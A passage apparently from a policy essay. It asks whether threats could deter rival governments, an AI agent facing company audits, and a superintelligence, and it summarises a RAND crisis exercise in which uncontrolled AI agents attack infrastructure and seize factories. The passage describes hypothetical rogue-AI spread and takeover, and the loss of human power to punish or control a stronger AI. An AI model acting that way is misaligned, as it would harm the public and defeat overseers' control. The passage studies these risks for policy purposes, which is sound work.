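| 2. It would lose something it values | Met: cities, economies and the AI project itself | Unknown: it may treat a penalty as a hint and not as a loss | Unknown: this depends on its goals and on what would replace it |
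| 3. It learns of the threat and understands it | Partly met: governments can talk, but the red line is vague | Met: it can read the notice if someone shows it | Met: it could understand any threat people made |
| 4. It expects the threat to be carried out | Partly met: secret sabotage is believable, missile strikes much less so | Partly met: some models respond to the stated risk and others hardly do | Unmet: it would know that people were too weak |
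| 5. It expects to be spared if it complies | Unmet so far: a rival can't reliably tell harmless projects from dangerous ones | Unknown: no experiment has isolated this | Met, but only because people can't hurt it either way |
| 6. The threatener can punish now and later | Partly met: sabotage is possible now, but perhaps not after a rival succeeds | Met: the company keeps control while the agent is within reach | Unmet: people have lost the power to punish |

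### One cyberattack and three suspects

A government in a crisis may not know which column of the table describes its situation. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that put people in this position. They ran it four times with a total of 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials. The participants played members of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president on security, and had about two hours to deal with a two-stage crisis.

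In the first stage, a cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. A week later in the story, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents were spreading through computer networks and taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

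In the first stage, participants wanted to do very different things depending on whom they suspected. The last column below is an inference from the scenario, because the exercise did not play out the results of each choice.

| Suspect | What participants favoured | Likely cost if AI agents were responsible |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and moving to forestall China in places such as the Taiwan Strait | A possible war with a country whose help they needed, while the agents kept spreading |
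| Terrorists | A broad international coalition, preferably including China | Some lost time, but useful partners |
| A rogue AI | Rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks | Little, if China agreed |

Smith and colleagues stress that these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Wrongly choosing the familiar analogy of a hostile state would therefore fail to stop the AI and also turn a possible partner into an enemy. The opposite mistake could also be serious, because if China had launched the attack, an American government that blamed a rogue AI might invite China to help secure its networks.

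The participants wanted better ways to deter foreign governments from taking advantage of the crisis, but against the AI they looked for means of attack, from isolating an infected data centre to disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulse weapons. In Schelling's terms, they had moved from deterrence to brute force, which made sense because they didn't know what the AI wanted. They also asked for research into what a rogue AI might want and how to communicate with it, which they would need before they could threaten something it valued.

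Some measures were worth taking whoever was responsible, so choosing them didn't depend on picking the right analogy under pressure. Participants suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing ready before any such crisis.

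The exercise is good evidence that people who have worked in government would respond very differently to the same damage depending on what they thought had caused it. It is not evidence of how likely such an attack is or how a real AI would behave, since it consisted of four discussions of an invented crisis. RAND wrote the scenario and deliberately emphasised the loss of control.

### How to misread the three cases

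The easiest mistake is to assume that a conclusion about one case holds for another. Threats might not work on a superintelligence even if they kept governments from racing, and success with audits would not carry over to it either. A company can punish today's agent because it controls the computers the agent runs on, but a much stronger AI might have taken that control away.

People can make the same mistake in the pessimistic direction by concluding from the third case that deterrence has no place in AI policy.

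Counting resemblances is no safer, because each column of the table has exactly two conditions that are clearly met, yet the three cases are not equally promising. The strongest AI understands people's threats and has no reason to fear punishment for good behaviour, but neither fact helps if people can't punish it for anything. Some failures are also more serious than others. Inspections might one day give rival states the assurance they lack, but it is hard to see what would give people back their power over an AI that had become more powerful than every state.

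When we don't know how an AI agent would respond to something, it is easy to assume it would respond as a person would. A manager may assume that an agent minds a penalty because an employee would. For the agent facing an audit, both the loss and the assurance are unknown. If each had an independent 50% chance of being present, a threat that needed both would have only a 25% chance of working, even if every other condition were met.

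If the manager is wrong about this, an audit may reveal the mistake while the company can still retrain the agent. People who made the same assumption about a much stronger AI might discover their mistake only when the threat failed. If we don't know whether an AI has anything to lose, it would also be a mistake to assume it has nothing.
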